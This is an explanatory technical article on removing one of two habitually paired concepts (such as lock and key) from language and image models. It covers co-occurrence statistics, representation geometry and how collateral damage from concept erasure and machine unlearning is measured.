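# Removing one of two habitually paired concepts from an AI model without damaging the other

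## Paired concepts and the task of removing one of them

Developers sometimes want to remove one concept from a trained AI model, such as an artist's style or the personal details of someone who has asked for them to be deleted. Research on this is most often called concept erasure or machine unlearning. The task is harder when the unwanted concept nearly always appeared alongside another in the training data, as with locks and keys. Suppose engineers remove "lock" from an image generator and then prompt it for "an old brass key on a wooden table". They wanted to keep keys, but whether the model still draws an intact key depends on how it represents the two concepts and how the engineers removed "lock".

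The *target* is the concept the engineers want to remove, and the *partner* is the concept that habitually appears with it and that they want to keep. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) call such pairs binomial. Besides lock and key, their list has needle and thread, sun and moon, camera and film, cup and saucer, and pen and pencil. Each target also has a paraphrase that should be removed with it, such as "latch" for lock or "mug" for cup. Another list has more sensitive pairs, such as blood and veins or cigarette and lungs. The roles depend only on the request, so "lock" becomes the partner when "key" is the concept to remove.

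Many paired concepts are not set phrases. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, start from the images that a prompt for the target produces and sort the other concepts in them into those to remove with the target and those to keep. If the target is nudity, "naked" should be removed and "person" kept. For Van Gogh, "Vincent" should be removed and stars kept, and for the tench, a fish, the Latin name should be removed and fresh water kept. Co-occurrence alone cannot separate the two groups, since "naked" and "person" both accompany nudity, so somebody has to decide which concepts belong to the target or adopt a rule for deciding.

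### What a concept is inside a model

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across different contexts. "Financial institution" is a concept in this sense, but the word "bank" is not, because it may mean a lender or the side of a river. A model may also use concepts that people have no name for.

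No labelled compartment holds the concept "lock". A neural network computes with long lists of numbers, its activations, and the obvious guess that each number (each neuron) stands for one concept fails, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many neurons, and the pattern they use most is a direction in the space of activations. On this picture an activation vector $h$ is roughly a weighted sum

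$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i u_i,$$

where $u_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is the strength of that concept in the present input. The projection $u_i^\top h$ gives an approximate reading of the strength, and adding or subtracting $u_i$ pushes the model's behaviour toward the concept or away from it.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that being able to read a concept from a model's activations does not establish that one can change it. A *probe*, a small classifier trained on the activations, may reliably detect "lock" along one direction, but subtracting that direction may not stop the model from producing locks. Also, not every concept is represented by a single direction. Some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. Even where a direction does work, Barez and colleagues caution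 that it may be only one of several places in which the model represents the concept, so deleting it would leave the others intact.

Two concepts are *entangled* when the representations or parameters a model uses for them overlap, so that changing one concept changes the other. *Collateral damage* is any loss in the model's handling of concepts that nobody meant to remove. Because paired concepts often occur together, damage to the removed concept's partner is the collateral damage most likely to matter.

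### How the two kinds of model work

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a sampling rule picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the negative log-likelihood of real text. This quantity is low when the model assigns high probability to the tokens that come next in that text.

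Most such models are transformers. Each token starts as a vector, and every layer adds to that vector instead of replacing it. Leaving out a normalising step, one layer computes

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

The attention part carries information between positions in the text, so that the vector at the end of "she put the key in the" comes to hold something about keys. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. Much of a model's recall of facts seems to happen there, which is why editing methods often aim at those matrices. After the last layer the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary:

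$$P(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{emb}(x)^\top \mathrm{unemb}(y)\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{emb}(x)$ is the final vector for the text $x$, $\mathrm{unemb}(y)$ is the stored vector for token $y$, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. For "lock" to be a likely next word, a final vector that carries a lot of information about keys has to score high against the stored vector for "lock". A model that predicts ordinary English well will have learned to give this pair a high score.

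A text-to-image diffusion model learns to undo noise. In the latent diffusion design of Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, on which the widely used generator Stable Diffusion rests, an encoder first compresses each training image into a smaller array of numbers, the latent. Training adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the latent, in an amount that a time step $t$ sets, and a network $\epsilon_\theta$ has to predict that noise from the noisy latent $z_t$, the time step and the prompt $y$:

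$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y))\big\|_2^2 .$$

The text encoder $\tau$ turns the prompt into one vector per token. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, and decodes the result into pixels.

The prompt gets into the picture through *cross-attention*. At each cross-attention layer the network forms queries from the half-finished image, and keys and values from the text:

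$$Q = W_Q\, f(z_t), \quad K = W_K\, \tau(y), \quad V = W_V\, \tau(y), \quad \text{output} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\tfrac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right) V,$$

where $f(z_t)$ is the network's current representation of the image and $d$ is the length of the query vectors. Each region of the image has a query. The layer compares it with the attention key of every token, and the closer the match, the more of that token's value flows into the region. (Attention keys have nothing to do with the keys that open locks; the name is an unlucky one for this subject.) The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the same for all prompts. Engineers who alter them so that "lock" yields something else are altering matrices through which "key" also has to pass. The token vectors themselves are contextual, as *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) notes in its summary of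 the design, so in the prompt "a lock and a key" the vector for "key" may already carry something of the lock.

One more device matters for erasure. When it generates an image, the program commonly runs the network both with the prompt and with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, y) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\big].$$

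This is classifier-free guidance with scale $s$. The bracketed term is in effect the model's estimate of what the prompt adds to a picture, and a well-known family of erasure methods trains the model to move in the opposite direction.

### Erasing, unlearning, editing and filtering

*Concept erasure* changes a model, or its internal representations, so that the model no longer produces a concept or a classifier can no longer detect it. The term is most common in work on image generators, where developers use erasure to prevent sexual images and the imitation of artists. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), which introduced an influential early method, uses an artist's name as the prompt that defines the style to erase. Many methods redirect that name to an *anchor*, which may be a harmless substitute concept or the empty prompt.

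*Machine unlearning* changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. The first motive was privacy, because European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data deleted, and retraining a large model after every request would cost too much. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word for a strict version. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the *forget set*, the part whose influence should be removed. The *retain set* is everything else, $R = D \setminus F$. Because training involves chance, the strict version compares distributions over models. Unlearning is exact if the altered model has the same distribution as a model trained from scratch on $R$, and approximate if the two distributions are close by some stated measure. Much of the work on language models has looser aims, such as making a model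 fail at questions about hazardous biology. In that work, and in concept erasure, the retain set is whatever examples or concepts the engineers tell the method to preserve, often a small sample.

Under the strict definition, correctly removing one of two paired concepts can leave the model worse at the other. If the forget set holds every image whose caption mentions a lock, it also includes many of the pictures of keys. A model retrained on the remaining images has fewer keys to learn from and may draw them worse, and under the strict definition those worse keys are the correct result. Yoon and colleagues take the same position on what they call derived capabilities, arguing that a skill that grew out of the forgotten data should survive only if the retrained model would have it too. Somebody erasing "lock" from an image generator, however, usually compares its keys with the ones it drew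 before, and may therefore count the same loss as damage.

*Model editing* is a small, targeted change to a model's weights that alters one fact or association. Developers want it mainly for correcting wrong or outdated facts, but it can also overwrite a fact that someone wants to keep private.

*Filtering the training data* takes place before the model is trained. A developer who fears that a model will help people make pathogens can leave out the relevant papers. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) observes that this is easier in one respect, because developers can search a dataset and delete items from it, which they can't do with a model's parameters. They must still decide what belongs to the concept. In the paper's example, a narrow filter for Spiderman misses people in Halloween costumes, while a wide one could also remove comic books,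 spiders, and the colours red and blue. A wide filter for locks would likewise remove most material about doors and much of the material about keys.

Any method that alters a finished model may achieve only *suppression*, in which a concept no longer appears in the output but information about it remains in the model. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two mechanisms of erasure. The model may avoid the target when a prompt names it, with the underlying knowledge intact, or it may lose the ability to generate the target. They expect the second mechanism to make the target harder to recover but to put nearby concepts at greater risk. The corresponding worry about the first is *leakage*, the return of the target after its supposed removal.

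### What exactly should go

"Remove lock" could refer to the word, the things it stands for, the ability to recognize a lock, or the habit of associating locks with keys. Each has quite different implications for the concept "key".

Engineers may only want the words "a lock" in a prompt to stop producing locks, and not mind if a lock turns up in a picture of a garden gate. The word "key" must then go on working as before, but a picture of a key may still contain a lock. One of the best-known erasure methods has a variant suited to this aim, which adjusts only the cross-attention layers, where text meets image. Another variant, for concepts that should vanish whatever the prompt, adjusts the remaining layers (*FlowErase-RL* (2026) describes both). Removing a concept by keyword is weak because people can ask for the same thing in other words. *Unlearn in Context* (Pham, Truong and colleagues,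 2026) argues that a fixed keyword is also too blunt, since it picks out a visual concept imprecisely and affects related ones. It proposes unlearning a concept "through the company it keeps", by training on paired contexts that help separate the target from its surroundings, which for a lock would often include a key.

If the depiction of locks should be removed, the model must not draw a lock for any prompt, which makes it harder to preserve keys. The model still has to draw keys well, even though locks appeared beside them in so many training images, and it has to produce something for the prompt "a key turning in a front door". In a language model, the counterpart of the depiction is a body of facts, and separating the two concepts is partly a logical problem. "A key opens a lock" is a fact about both keys and locks, so deleting it removes some of what the model knows about keys, while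 keeping it leaves some knowledge of locks. Yoon and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about entailment. If a model should forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether it may still state that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital. No algorithm can settle such cases, because the answer depends on what the person requesting the removal wanted.

Removing a model's ability to recognize a concept is a stricter goal still. A model that cannot draw a lock on request may still classify photographs of locks, or restore a lock when asked to fill in a blanked-out part of an image. Developers sometimes want to keep that ability. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter for blocking pictures of Spiderman must itself be able to identify Spiderman, so the system as a whole cannot lose the concept entirely. When developers do want to remove recognition, co-occurrence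 makes it harder. Suppose that nine in ten photographs containing a key also contain a lock. Any classifier that can detect the key can then guess "lock" and be right nine times in ten, using no information about locks except that they usually appear with keys. Making locks strictly undetectable in such data would mean discarding some of the model's information about keys.

Finally, the engineers might want to remove only the link, so that the model still draws locks and keys but no longer adds one because the other appears in the prompt. The model should keep the key's shape, uses and name, and lose only the tendency to add a lock. Kim and colleagues' example of nudity and "person" shows why the link matters even when one concept does have to be removed. The prompt "a person" should produce a clothed person, which means removing the association with nudity without weakening the concept of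 a person.

### Two senses of "inevitable"

The claim that removing one of two paired concepts inevitably harms the other can be strong or weak. The stronger claim is that no possible change to the model would remove the target completely and leave its partner intact. The weaker claim is that every method built so far does some harm because of how the methods work. Failed experiments, however many there are, support the weaker claim but leave the stronger one open. The stronger claim needs an argument from mathematics or definitions that specifies what is to be removed. If that includes a fact the two concepts share, the partner trivially loses it too. If only the word is to be removed, it is hard to see why harm to the partner would be inevitable.

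Researchers disagree about why removing one concept damages the other. In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) attribute much of the damage to the removal methods. A common technique subtracts everything along the target concept's direction, which in their view fails to distinguish the target's identity from the visual structure it shares with other concepts. Kim and colleagues suspect the cause is in the model. Encoders such as CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, may represent co-occurring concepts in overlapping regions, making them hard to separate even with a careful method. Both explanations could be right, because a model can represent two concepts close together and a crude method can still do more damage than that closeness makes unavoidable.

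## How co-occurrence in training data ties two concepts together

How close together a model represents two concepts depends a good deal on how often they appeared together in its training data. Raw counts are a poor guide to this. "Lock" shares nearly every passage with "the", and nobody would call those two words a pair. The useful quantity is how much more often two words meet than their separate frequencies would predict, and the standard measure of it is *pointwise mutual information* (PMI):

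$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

Suppose a researcher cuts a body of text into 1,000 short windows and finds "lock" in 40 of them, "key" in 50 and both words in 20. If the two were independent, about 0.04 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 2 windows would contain both. The observed count is ten times higher, so the PMI is $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$, or about 2.3 in natural logarithms. A PMI of zero means that two words appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, as would be roughly true of "lock" and "the". A negative PMI means that they appear together less often than chance predicts. For image generators, the same formula applies to captions instead of windows.

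### From counts to vectors

The link between such counts and the inside of a neural network is clearest for word embeddings, the vectors that older language systems learned for each word. The popular embedding program word2vec gives every word two vectors, $w$ for when the word is at the centre of a window and $c$ for when it is a neighbour. It learns to estimate the probability that a pair of words came from real text, using $\sigma(w \cdot c) = 1/(1+e^{-w \cdot c})$. For each real pair, it also makes $k$ fake ones by drawing the neighbour at random.

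In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which vectors win this game. The best estimate for any pair is the share of its appearances that are real. Setting $\sigma(w \cdot c)$ equal to that share gives $e^{w \cdot c} = \text{real}/\text{fake}$. The number of fake pairs is $k$ times what chance predicts, so

$$w \cdot c = \mathrm{PMI}(w,c) - \log k.$$

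With $k = 5$, "lock" and "key" form ten real pairs for every five fake ones, so the product settles at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and the program estimates a two-in-three chance that a lock–key pair is real. For a pair with zero PMI, the product would settle at about −1.6.

A table of PMI values has a row and a column for every word. Word2vec in effect factorises this co-occurrence matrix, writing it as the product of two much narrower ones. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary, from English Wikipedia, had 189,533 words, while their vectors had between 100 and 1,000 numbers. Vectors that short cannot fit every entry, so the factorisation is only approximate, and training favours accuracy on frequent pairs.

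Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use a tidier version with one vector per word. They start from the table

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)},$$

which is close to the PMI when the association is weak and can never exceed 2. For "lock" and "key" it is 0.018/0.011, or about 1.6. The word vectors come from the leading eigenvectors of this table, each of which is a pattern of co-occurrence that runs through many words at once. If the vectors have enough dimensions, and the table has no negative eigenvalues, the inner product of two word vectors equals the table's entry for that pair. Two words with a high PMI must therefore have vectors that point partly the same way, with a cosine ρ above zero.

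To a surprising extent, this carries over to transformers, even though they learn from whole passages and with a different objective. Karkada and colleagues observed that how often two months are mentioned together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They proved that embeddings learned from such statistics should arrange the months in a circle, and found this shape both in word embeddings and in the internal representations of large language models. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, did the same for categories. Using WordNet, a database that sorts things into categories and subcategories, they found that words close together in the hierarchy co-occur more often, and that the association falls roughly exponentially with distance. From this alone they predicted that the main axis of variation (after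 one that tracks only how general a word is) should separate animals from plants, and the next ones birds from fish and flowers from trees. The stored output vectors of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, matched these predictions far better than the same vectors with their labels shuffled.

The proofs cover only word embeddings. In transformers, the theory's predictions match measurements, but nobody has derived this match from how transformers train. The theory also gives each word a single fixed vector, whereas a transformer adjusts a word's vector to its context. Karkada and colleagues show this with "May", whose ambiguity distorts the circle formed by the months' vectors until a prompt makes clear that the word refers to the month.

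### Meeting in the text and having similar neighbours

Two words can become linked without appearing together if they appear near the same other words. "Colour" and "color" rarely appear in the same document, because writers choose one spelling and stick to it, but both appear near "red", "bright", "hair" and "paint". By contrast, "Canada" and "snow", an example that Levy and Goldberg use for another purpose, often appear together, but the words with neighbours most like Canada's are presumably the names of other countries.

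Word2vec represents direct co-occurrence and similarity of contexts in different places. Direct co-occurrence determines the product of one word's centre vector and the other's neighbour vector. Similar contexts bring two words' centre vectors together, because both must give similar products with the neighbour vectors of shared context words such as "red" and "bright". A transformer's output layer has a comparable division. Text about keys scores high against the stored vector for "lock" because the two words often occur together. "Cat" and "dog" can both fill the gap in "she took her sick … to the vet", and their stored vectors come to resemble each other because many such texts must score high against both.

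Most familiar pairs often appear together and also have similar neighbours, partly because appearing together creates shared neighbours. In the example above, 20 of the 40 windows with "lock" also contain "key", and any third word in those windows, such as "door" or "turn", counts as a neighbour of both. Words can have similar neighbours without often appearing together, as the two spellings of "colour" show, although "cat" and "dog" often appear together too.

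Work on erasure mixes pairs of concepts that resemble each other with pairs that often appear together. The shared structure that worries Upman and colleagues comes mostly from resemblance, such as the features common to all cartoon characters or all faces. Kim and colleagues mostly use pairs that co-occur, such as the tench and fresh water, which look nothing alike. A method that protects whatever resembles the target may therefore leave a co-occurring partner unprotected.

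### More features than dimensions

A language model has to keep track of far more features than its activation vectors have dimensions. It manages this by *superposition*, in which features share dimensions and their directions are no longer all perpendicular. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, define it by two conditions. Each feature's direction has a non-zero inner product with at least one other, and some decoder can nevertheless recover every feature accurately. The effect of sharing is visible in what a simple decoder reads out for feature $i$:

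$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big).$$

The first term is the signal. The sum is interference from the other features present, $b_i$ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. On the older view of superposition, interference is noise, so the network keeps the products $w_i \cdot w_j$ small and uses a negative $b_i$ to cut off what remains.

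That view assumes that features occur independently of one another. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to compress and then restore lists recording which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of text. With real text, the network placed co-occurring words so that their interference helped. When "December" was present, it raised the reading for "Christmas", usually correctly. The effect was most striking for "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members. The network could barely restore any one of these words when given it alone, but in normal text it recovered more than half of the variance. The surrounding words improved the result for 81% of the test passages that mentioned "Beatles".

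In a network like this one, part of the evidence for "Beatles" comes from the band members' names, so deleting the names weakens the evidence for "Beatles". If interference between the two concepts were only noise, deleting one would, if anything, make the other easier to read.

How much the directions overlap depends on the network as well as on the data. Prieto and colleagues found clear clusters of related words in a network with 200 dimensions and weaker ones at 800. The clusters came back at 800 when they added weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. Weight decay favors overlap because giving each feature its own direction requires a total squared weight roughly equal to the number of features, while using overlapping directions for correlated features requires only about as much as the number of dimensions. As the number of dimensions approached the number of features,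 the directions became perpendicular even though the words co-occurred as often as before.

Extra dimensions do not reduce the overlap between associated words in word2vec, because training pushes the inner products of their vectors to match the association. This difference affects whether removing one concept must damage the other. A language model of any size has to store the association between "key" and "lock" somewhere, but it could do so in a weight matrix that maps the key direction to a separate, perpendicular lock direction. Co-occurrence therefore does not strictly force the two concepts to overlap in the middle of the network, though a shortage of dimensions, together with weight decay, makes overlap likely.

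### When the measuring tool does the merging

Researchers can't see a large model's features directly, so some of the overlap they find may come from their tools. One popular tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each entry, or latent, stands for one concept, so an engineer could find the latent for "lock" and switch it off.

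Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed that an autoencoder mixes correlated features when its dictionary of latents is too small. They built artificial activations from two perpendicular features and trained an autoencoder with one latent. When the features occurred independently, the latent matched the first exactly. When the second occurred only alongside the first, the latent also included the second, at about a quarter of the first's weight. Training produces this mixture because it reconstructs the data better on average than a pure feature does. Chanin and colleagues also tried dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents on the language models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Larger dictionaries mixed features much less, but none avoided it completely. Larger dictionaries also have a separate problem, which is that the latent for a general concept stops responding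 to specific cases that have their own latents.

A sparse autoencoder with a large enough dictionary can still learn the wrong features if too few latents may be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested this with 50 artificial features, of which 11 were active on average. When they allowed only five active latents, the autoencoder learned mixtures of correlated features and had a mean squared error of 2.73. The correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit, so choosing by reconstruction error would select the wrong dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used sparse autoencoders have this limit set too low.

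Averaging can go wrong in the same way. A simple method for finding the direction for "lock" is to average the activations over all windows that contain a lock and subtract the average over all windows. Suppose the model represents locks and keys by perpendicular directions of equal length. In the 1,000 windows, half of the lock windows contain a key, against 5% of windows overall. The method therefore gives a direction that contains 0.45 of the key direction along with 0.96 of the lock direction, and its cosine with the key direction is about 0.42. An engineer who removes it will also remove part of the key direction, even though the model's directions for the two concepts did not overlap.

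### Paired concepts in CLIP

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and the text encoder processes the prompts in the early versions of Stable Diffusion that many erasure experiments use. CLIP is trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls the vectors of a picture and its own caption together and pushes those of mismatched pictures and captions apart.

Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, explain how this loss ties an object to its usual surroundings. They split the vector of an image containing object $x$ in context $z$ into

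$$f(\text{image}) = e(x) + e(z) + r(x,z) + \eta,$$

where $e(x)$ and $e(z)$ are the contributions of the object and the context, $r(x,z)$ depends on the combination, and $\eta$ is a remainder. When $x$ and $z$ often occur together, training enlarges the combination term. It also increases the similarity between the context's part of the image vector and the object's part of the text vector, and PMI governs how strongly. Their experiments show the result: a picture of the usual background with no object in it can still score well for the object's name. If the same holds for smaller things, a photograph of a key on its own would already match "lock" to some degree.

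Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how much a model's recognition of an object depends on what else is in the picture and how often the two appear together in training data. They used the captions of LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned images, to compute pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. They then generated 200,000 test pictures that each combined an object with an accessory. CLIP's accuracy in naming the object correlated almost perfectly with the pair's PMI (r = 0.97), and was 14 percentage points higher for the top 5% of PMI values than for the bottom 5%. Larger models narrowed the gap only from 14.8 to 13.4 points. Pasting a small picture of something that rarely occurs with the object into an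 ordinary photograph also lowered accuracy, by up to ten points. The dependence carried over to LLaVA, a language model that uses CLIP to process images, which tended to answer "yes" to questions about concepts that often occur together, whatever the picture showed.

CLIP can mix up the properties of two objects in an image. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) showed it a lemon beside an eggplant and asked for the lemon's colour. CLIP chose purple. They attribute this to the word "lemon" already accounting for the yellow fruit, so that "purple" improves the match by covering the eggplant. Across 494 images of two fruits or vegetables, CLIP named the right colour less often than chance and gave the other object's colour about 80% of the time. When the colours were unnatural, such as a red lemon and a green eggplant, it chose between them roughly at random. The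 same bias appeared for parts and wholes, such as camera and lens or plant and leaves, and tended to shrink as the association weakened. OFA, a model trained only to predict the next token, showed little or no bias. This suggests that the contrastive loss is a cause, although OFA also differs from CLIP in other ways.

Despite these failures, direct measurements suggest that CLIP stores paired concepts at least partly separately. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) finds that the vector for a scene is close to a sum of one component per object, which explains 90% or more of the variance for text and 75–84% for images. Subtracting one object's component and adding another's gives roughly the vector of the edited scene. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), simple classifiers could also recover which attribute belonged to which object.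 Their accuracy stayed above 80% on text vectors however many objects there were, but fell from about 90% to 60% on image vectors as scenes became crowded. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) infers from less direct evidence that CLIP hardly encodes objects separately, because its attention maps show it attending to the dog in a picture while classifying the cat.

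The evidence is consistent if each encoder keeps objects fairly distinct and much of the confusion arises when CLIP compares an image with a text. That would be mildly encouraging for erasure, since a generator like Stable Diffusion uses only the text encoder, where objects are better separated. However, two components can combine additively and still have a cosine well above zero, and the generator's own layers learned from the same pictures of locks beside keys. The overlap in CLIP that Kim and colleagues suspect therefore remains a possible but unproven cause of the damage.

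### Deleting the meetings does not delete the tie

Deleting the passages in which two concepts appear together may not separate them. Karkada and colleagues tried something similar with the months. In a co-occurrence table for the 25,000 most common words of English Wikipedia, they blanked out every entry that linked one month with another, then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings. Eleven of the months (they left out the ambiguous "May") still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products between the months' vectors were close to the entries they had removed.

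The months keep their order after the deletion because other words also carry information about the season. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near "August". Each such word helps determine where the months belong. Karkada and colleagues prove that the eigenvalues of the seasonal patterns grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deletion affects only 144 entries, so with a large vocabulary the leading patterns barely change. In their tests with small vocabularies, a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

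Locks and keys are probably linked in a similar way, through shared words such as "door", "drawer" and "burglar", just as "ski" and "beach" link words for times of year. Nobody seems to have run the experiment. If they are, filtering out the documents that contain both "lock" and "key" would leave much of the tie in place. The effect depends on compressing the co-occurrence table into fewer dimensions than there are words. Without compression, each inner product would equal its own entry in the table, and the deleted links would stay deleted. The theory also concerns attributes that a great many words share, and far fewer words relate to locks than to the time of year, so it may apply less well to locks and keys.

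The same redundancy could protect the partner. If dozens of words help to fix the position of "key", removing "lock" from the training data takes away only one of them, and the rest should keep "key" in roughly the same position. But once a model is trained, editing a direction that all of those words share can disturb them together.

### Links that co-occurrence does not explain

How often words appear together predicts a good deal about a model's geometry, but a transformer also learns things that these counts don't capture. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, followed small models through training to see when this learning happens. They used transcripts of adults talking with young children, annotated with what was going on in the room. Every noun had two unrelated tokens, one for the object in the scene and one for the spoken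 word, so a model had to learn that the "book" on the floor and the "book" in the conversation belong together. They tested whether the scene token made the matching spoken word easier to predict than a token for some other object did.

In transformers, the advantage appeared and kept growing throughout training. Early on, the number of times a word's two tokens had appeared in the same stretch of text predicted the size of the advantage fairly well. Later that relation weakened while the advantage kept growing, so the models were no longer relying on the counts alone. In LSTMs, an older kind of network, the advantage was small and hardly grew, and it followed the counts more and more closely. When photographs replaced the written scene descriptions, the relation between the counts and the advantage in transformers again rose and then fell.

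Wu and colleagues traced the skill to particular attention heads, units within an attention layer, mostly in the middle of the network. These heads carry information from the scene token to the position just before the spoken word. Late in training, switching them off raised the average negative log-probability of the correct word (higher means a worse prediction) from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of random heads left it at 4.76. At least part of the link between two tokens can therefore lie in heads that retrieve information about one token when the model has to predict the other, outside either token's vector. An engineer might be able to weaken such a link without changing the concepts it joins. But the pairs in this study were two forms of the same noun, and we don't yet know whether a large model links different concepts, such as a lock and its key, in the same way.

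## How damage to the partner is measured

Researchers typically test an edited language model on a broad exam such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects. Hardly any of these questions involve keys, so a model that has lost only the link between "lock" and "key" can score about the same as one whose concept of a key is ruined. If 20 questions in 10,000 depend on keys, getting all 20 wrong lowers the score by at most 0.2 percentage points.

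### Why general scores miss the partner

The standard measure of image quality is FID (Fréchet inception distance). A trained image network turns every picture into a vector, and FID compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the vectors for generated pictures ($g$) with those for real photographs ($r$):

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_g - \mu_r\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_r - 2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\big).$$

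A lower score is better. The formula doesn't include the prompts, so a model that draws a convincing street scene when prompted for a key may score just as well. The CLIP score takes the prompts into account by averaging the similarity between CLIP's vector for each picture and its vector for the prompt. Researchers usually compute both scores using captions from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes.

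Kim and colleagues report that when the erasure method MACE removed Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion, FID improved from 14.12 to 12.60, but the share of prompts for stars that produced recognisable stars fell from 89% to 5%. The CLIP score did drop in that case, but it is a poor measure of damage to the partner. When MACE and another method, AdvUnlearn, were each used to remove nudity, the resulting models had almost the same CLIP score (0.2931 and 0.2925), yet prompts for a person worked 95% of the time with MACE and 36% with AdvUnlearn. Even on the prompt "A person", two edited models scored 0.1918 and 0.1917, while an object detector found a person in 71% of the first model's pictures and 92% of the second's.

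In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for damage to language models that the exams miss. They define a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, although the forget set does not contain the answer. To find holes near the removed material, they took keywords from the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions around them. For example, if the forget set explains how to mix two substances into a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 10.

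RMU, one of the four methods tested, disturbs a model's activations on the text to be forgotten, which here was about hazardous biology. It lowered MMLU accuracy from 58.5% to 57.4%, but the average grade on the nearby questions fell from 7.8 to 4.5, and 46% of the answers got the lowest grade. A method based on negative preference optimisation, which treats the text to be forgotten as an example of a bad answer, did not lower MMLU accuracy, but the grade on nearby questions fell from 7.3 to 3.7. Part of the contrast may come from the form of the tests, since picking the right option is easier than writing a coherent answer. Scores on TruthfulQA, another exam, rose for three of the methods, probably because they had used its questions as their retain set.

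To get the paper's best-known figure, 98.7%, Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to write questions that the unlearned model would answer as badly as possible, then kept the questions that drew gibberish. Nearly all of RMU's answers to those questions got the lowest grade. This shows that a determined search can find more failures, in RMU's case on subjects similar to those of the first questions, but it doesn't measure how common such failures are. The 46% is closer to an ordinary failure rate, although it is based on only 105 questions.

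A model can also lose a way of phrasing things. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) takes harmless patterns from the answers the model is meant to forget, such as step-by-step instructions or the phrase "fill A with B", and applies them to benign topics. It then measures how often the model refuses and how good its answers are when it doesn't refuse.

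### Scoring the target and the partner separately

EraseBench, the benchmark that Amara and colleagues built around their lists of related concepts, uses CLIP as a classifier. Write $A(c)$ for the percentage of pictures prompted with concept $c$ that CLIP recognises as $c$. Then

$$\mathrm{Eff} = A(\text{target}), \qquad \mathrm{Gen} = A(\text{paraphrases}), \qquad \mathrm{Sens} = A(\text{related concepts to keep}).$$

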